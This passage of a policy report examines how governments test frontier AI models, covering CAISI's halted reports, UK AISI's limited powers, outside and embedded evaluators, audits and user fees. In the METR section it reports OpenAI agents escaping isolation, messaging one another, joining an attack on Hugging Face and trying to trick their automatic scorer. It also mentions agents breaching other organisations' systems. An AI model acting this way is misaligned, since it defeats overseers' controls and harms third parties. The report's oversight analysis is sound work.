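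The timing also suggests that test results were not the main reason for the order. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If measured ability had been decisive, April would have been the time to act. The government could reasonably answer that many more people could use the June models, since Fable 5 was on public sale. That would be a good reason for concern, but not one that depended on CAISI's latest measurements.

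Transformer reports that CAISI was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and later approved it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models faced similar restrictions within weeks of each other, and no public technical finding explains why the restrictions on either model began or ended.

A defender of the administration might say this is how government should work, because testers can estimate how likely a model is to break into a network, but elected leaders have to weigh that risk against trade, diplomacy and the cost to American companies. CAISI's results may also have mattered in classified discussions that Transformer's sources did not see. Still, a government that had acted on its test results could usually say what kind of result had changed its mind, even if it kept the details secret. Without that explanation, developers can't tell what they would need to fix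 before the next launch.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In May the Commerce Department removed a section on CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

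The halt can't have been complete at first, because CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out after the middle of July. Perhaps the administration made exceptions, or stopped only the reports on American models. If it stopped only those, the public could read about the weaknesses of foreign models but not of domestic ones. That would suit a centre whose duties include defending American technology abroad, but it would make its assessments look like advocacy. Even the reports on foreign models seem to have ended by 8 November, when the Associated Press said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

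Without reports, outsiders can hardly judge the centre's work. Transformer found no weaknesses credited to CAISI in the companies' accounts of GPT-5.6 or of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI may have found none, or it may have reported them privately, or the most important tests may have been classified. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and many people in Washington consider its technical talent among the best in the city. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that the team could find serious flaws in 2025, but it has since lost staff and two directors, and there is no public evidence of whether it still can.

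Some findings need to stay secret, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals. UK AISI also withholds a good deal, but it published enough about Mythos Preview, the July incident and Zero Energy for outsiders to criticise its methods. Its incident report was probably the most embarrassing document it issued all year, and other testers can use it to avoid the same mistakes. CAISI could publish similar summaries without revealing anything useful to attackers.

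### Influence or independence?

In the autumn the administration asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The AP did not name the office, but it may be that of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited in the spring to help manage the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. The administration has tied its economic policy to the success of American AI companies and would not welcome a report that delayed a major launch. Even without explicit orders, a tester who has seen one director lose his job after four days may choose softer wording. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped non-partisan or bipartisan experts would do this work.

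The argument in favour is that closeness to the president's staff could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Independence had not helped it in June, when officials took little notice of its tests of an important model. A tester who can speak to the president's staff directly has a better chance of being heard before the decision. The British institute gains from similar links. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister until September, and few people thought this meant ministers were rewriting its results.

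The British arrangement is less worrying because UK AISI continued to publish. If a minister tried to play down a finding, outsiders could compare the minister's account with the institute's own. CAISI was publishing nothing when it moved closer to the White House, so outsiders could not make that comparison. The new reporting line would be easier to defend if the centre could publish a short summary of every major assessment by a fixed date, with secret details removed. Officials would get early access to the findings but have less opportunity to bury them.

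The centre also needs a clearer role. The White House has asked AI companies to police themselves, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what part government testing then plays. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, worries that officials are treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Car buyers can use the crash test results that the federal government publishes, as the Associated Press points out, but people choosing an AI model cannot use CAISI's results in the same way.

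### The British institute's lack of powers

UK AISI has more influence than CAISI, but British ministers have not yet given anyone the power to act on its findings when a developer refuses to. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that British regulators can't stop the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants a single independent body with the power to impose sanctions.

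A House of Commons committee gave a more detailed account in November, identifying ten weaknesses, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt unsafe development. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend services. UK AISI would remain separate and supply technical evidence, while ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

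Keeping the institute separate from the regulator could preserve developers' trust in it, but less so if the institute passed on everything its testers learned. Parliament would have to decide which findings the institute must report. A sensible rule might let it keep ordinary weaknesses between itself and the developer while they fix them, but require it to report any danger the developer refuses to address.

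Ministers have moved cautiously. In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he announced the government might strengthen a cybersecurity bill before Parliament. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that officials were also working with UK AISI and the NCSC on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. By then, two government trials had used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in public systems.

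Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government was only considering compulsory incident reports, and the duty to report might fall on the victims of an attack instead of the companies whose models carried it out.

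It is hard to say how much of this activity was due to the institute. Narayan spoke after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including the Australian government's, and those incidents would have alarmed ministers anyway. UK AISI probably made the response better informed. The extra repairs to government systems and the advice to companies are real gains, but they depend on cooperation. If a developer had decided in 2026 to release a model that the institute considered dangerous, ministers would have known about the danger early but would have had no AI law to stop the release.

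### The Super Intelligence Force

The American government may change its approach again in 2027. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had formally established by 8 November. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times. Counted from those dates, the report should be due between early February and early March 2027.

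Under its charter, the group is reportedly meant to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement could give CAISI information that it now gets only if companies volunteer it. But CAISI may have little say, because its parent, the Commerce Department, is not among the agencies that Hindustan Times lists as working with the group. The list includes the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

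Clayton has said he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk, though those regulators also have legal authority. Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who helped draft the Great American AI Act, objected that the group lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Unless Congress acts on the group's recommendations, a future president could drop them as easily as the administration stopped CAISI's reports.

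## Could emergency teams, outside evaluators or other agencies do the job instead?

A standing team costs money every year, and CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that officials can ignore one. A government might instead gather experts only when an emergency begins, leave the testing to private evaluators, give the job to an existing agency, or share the work with other countries. The table roughly compares these options with a team like UK AISI.

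| Option | Speed | Skill | Access to closed models | Independence | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Days to weeks | Good, if it keeps its staff | Early, but voluntary | Fairly good | About $60–90 million a year |
| Emergency team | Months, unless it can borrow tests | Uneven | Has to negotiate during the emergency | Depends on who sets it up | Low in quiet years |
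| Private evaluators | Weeks to months | Often excellent, but without secret knowledge | Sometimes very deep, on the company's terms | Weakened by the need for access | Little or nothing |
| Security agencies and government laboratories | Weeks, if staff are free | Excellent in their own fields | Depends on the agency | Good towards developers, weaker towards ministers | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
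| Allied governments | Soon after the ally finishes | As good as the ally's | Whatever the ally can share | Depends on the ally | A few staff |

### Emergency teams

Surge capacity is the staff and money that a government brings in after an emergency has begun. The White House task force on Mythos Preview came together within days, but an emergency group may contain nobody who can test a model. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the first White House response to Mythos: two cabinet secretaries, the national cyber director, a senior export-control official and three presidential aides. A group like that can decide which agencies get a model and how to respond to an assessment, but somebody else has to produce the assessment.

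Money and borrowed staff could also arrive fairly quickly, the money from the Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses and the staff from other agencies. But IFP calls staff loans and similar measures "piecemeal" and says they wouldn't be enough even for its limited version of CAISI.

New money and borrowed staff can't make a developer disclose a model earlier or a 40-hour test run finish sooner, and they can't do much about missing tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency team needs 30 days to recruit and vet its members, 60 days to build a simple set of tests, and 30 days for the assessment, like the standing team in the earlier example. It would report after 120 days, which is roughly when an open-weight model might catch up at hacking. Using public tests would cut this to 60 days, but the answers to those tests may have been in the models' training data.

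Extra people are more useful for reading transcripts and for repairing vulnerable systems afterwards. A government could get more from them by keeping a reserve of former testers who hold current security clearance and get some practice each year. If a team of 100 lost 20 people a year, and half of those leaving agreed to stay on call for three years, it would have 30 reservists. Some would by then work for developers, so they couldn't test their employer's models and probably couldn't test its rivals' models either. The reserve also depends on a standing team to train its members.

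The best argument for an emergency team is that it costs little in quiet years. That saving is smaller when sudden advances are frequent, and AI hacking ability probably jumped twice in 2026.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Private evaluators faced a difficult case after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

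METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits and published their report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. UK AISI needed about as long for its autumn findings, so outside evaluators can work about as fast as a standing team once a company gives them access.

OpenAI gave them a good deal of access. They read the agents' unedited reasoning, which UK AISI can't always do, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But on their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If OpenAI had not invited them back for the third visit, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually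 used.

The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour. Without that ability, they could describe what the agents did but not establish how training had produced it.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. Officials would have needed answers to all three to decide whether the company could safely resume testing.

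OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They stood by those conclusions but admitted that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

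The researchers also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about two working weeks per transcript and 50 years for the whole set. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and could have misled the researchers without their noticing. A government team would have had the same problem, but it could have built and checked its reading tools before the emergency.

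METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. By the earlier estimate, CAISI's regular budget pays for about $700,000 of computing a year, so this investigation would have used more than half of that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how, in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of "employee-level access". Later that month six large companies signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

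Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but Accenture has a different conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company.

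OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
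| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors may learn things that UK AISI does not, such as how a developer trains its leading models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will share source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment requires. An embedded evaluator might therefore notice a sudden advance months before a model's launch, or in a model that the company never planned to sell.

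Outside assessors depend on access that a company can restrict or end. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomed the agreements and thought the assessors were well chosen, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but the approach is awkward for an assessor that is meant to be independent.

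Some restrictions are reasonable, because source code is valuable and a leak could help criminals. The agreement with Apollo Research also makes restrictions easier to notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement. Apollo can use that right to tell readers that some evidence is missing, though it still won't have the evidence itself.

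Speed is another problem for a government that hopes to rely on these assessments. Apollo's four-month project will end around mid-March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, which concentrates on the quality of OpenAI's tests. Neither project aims to give officials a quick account of what a new model can do. Public reports may also be delayed, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but officials may need to know sooner. The agreements would protect the public better if assessors could warn a government team privately as soon as they found something urgent.

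### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

A law can stop a company from dismissing its evaluators. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Audits are a good way to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but they're less suited to responding to a sudden advance. If auditors came once a year, a new model would go unaudited for six months on average, by which time an open-weight model might match it at hacking. A state also can't easily give auditors the secret knowledge that some weapons tests need.

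The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license independent organisations to audit developers' models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, according to Transformer.

Much would depend on who chose and paid the auditors, because a developer free to choose would have a reason to pick a lenient one. The best evidence comes from a very different industry, in an experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. CAISI could adopt all three rules,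 but rechecking an AI audit would require people who could have done the audit themselves.

AI audits are also harder to standardise than pollution readings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A licensing body would have to keep revising its requirements as its tests became less accurate, so CAISI would need more, or at least different, technical staff to run this system well.

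Developers may set up their own body first. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency with its own experts, supervises that body. An AI version without an equivalent supervisor would be much weaker.

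### Other government bodies

The National Security Agency probably knows more about hacking than any civilian testing team, and it already has a leading role under Trump's June order. It could replace CAISI for the most sensitive hacking tests. But it is a poor choice for biology or for models that escape their developers' control, and it has little experience explaining its findings to the public.

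The Energy Department's laboratories have a similar advantage in nuclear weapons, and they also have some of the world's largest supercomputers. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to that department, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Whether or not it moves, IFP expects other agencies to help CAISI build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. Such tests need weapons scientists to recognise dangerous answers and language model specialists to make sure the results reflect the model's full ability.

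The Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to check the NSA's work. Under the plan in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Pentagon would have federally funded research centres test the models. Universities or non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped the Pentagon develop its cybersecurity standard for contractors.

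A centre would test a model in a secure setting and report one of three results for each standard: above the threshold, below it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The proposal's cost estimate is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, which is two to five times CAISI's regular funding.

The centres would be more independent of AI developers than most private evaluators are, because they don't depend on their money. They would be less independent of the NSA. All the proposed centres have sponsors among the agencies carrying out the order, and a centre might hesitate to embarrass the people who renew its contract. A second test would still catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than dishonesty.

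The Federation of American Scientists concedes that it would take time for the Pentagon to issue a new task order when a developer volunteered a model. If this extra step took two weeks, it would use up nearly half of the government's 30-day maximum. A general order signed in advance would avoid most of the delay.

The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a new laboratory for the Commerce Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that the laboratory could recruit from the same pool of people as industry more easily than a normal government office can. This would help with the pay ceiling, though the laboratory still couldn't offer shares. If it had permanent staff, tests and access agreements, it would be a standing team with a different employer.

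### Sharing the work between countries

Under a memorandum signed in 2024, Britain and the United States have jointly tested some unreleased models as well as Kimi K3. Joint testing means that neither side has to build every test, and each can check the other's results. The arrangement did not protect Britain's access in September 2026.

A wider network of national institutes began work in November 2024, with ten members including Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union. In joint exercises, the members have mainly compared ways of testing models that were already available, for example by giving AI agents the same tasks in several languages. They share methods and lessons much more readily than access to unreleased models. Developers grant that access to particular governments, and a British tester can't pass a closed model on to a colleague in Singapore.

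Pooling makes most sense for small countries. A country that spent $2 million a year on a few specialists could read British findings, repeat some tests on open-weight models and advise its own hospitals and power companies. It couldn't justify spending $80 million to repeat everything UK AISI does. But it would learn only what Britain chose or was allowed to share. And if several countries relied on one test and the test was wrong, they would all make the same mistake.

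### Could developers pay, as drug companies do?

A government that wanted more capacity without using taxpayers' money could charge AI developers. American companies have paid fees towards the review of their drugs since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Before then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. The agency had about 1,300 staff reviewing drugs in 1992 and roughly twice as many a dozen years later. In return for the fees, it agreed to deadlines, which were at first 12 months for most ordinary applications.

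The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The drugs did not obviously become less safe. For safety reasons, companies withdrew about 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after.

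The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The evidence here is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. For the first ten years, the agency also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which companies had less reason to want. Both points suggest that the fees pushed the agency to prioritise speed, but neither shows that companies bought approvals.

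The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, a drug company can't sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval, so it gains from a faster review. An American AI developer can launch without CAISI's approval, so it has much less reason to pay for more testers. Second, the FDA mostly examines trials that companies have already run under its rules, so more reviewers could shorten the wait by a year. AI testers run many of their own tests within weeks, and in the earlier example doubling their number saved only six days.

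CAISI would also depend on far fewer payers. If the five developers with agreements split the $84 million cost of IFP's full version, each would pay about $17 million a year. They could easily afford it, but if one left, the centre would lose a fifth of its budget. Chinese developers of open-weight models would presumably pay nothing. A compulsory charge set by law would be safer than voluntary fees, especially if the money went to the Treasury and Congress gave the centre a fixed budget. The law should not promise developers a launch date in return.

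### Which jobs could a government hand over?

A permanent federal laboratory could replace CAISI if it had the same access and a direct route to officials. A small country could rely mostly on a trusted ally. Either arrangement would still need a standing team, employed by the laboratory or the ally.

Emergency staff, private evaluators and licensed auditors can't replace the government team, but they could take over much of its work. Contractors could build test networks, and METR could investigate incidents. Government testers would still need to choose the urgent questions, repeat a sample of the results and notice when a company had left something out. They would also need their own access to models, because a developer could end its agreement with an outside evaluator and leave officials with no independent information.

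A government that contracted out most of the testing might manage with a staff of about 30, roughly CAISI's estimated size in mid-2026. They would have to be unusually experienced, since they would spend much of their time checking the work of specialists who earned more than they did. They would also need to run some tests themselves, because people who only read others' results gradually lose the ability to tell when those results are wrong.
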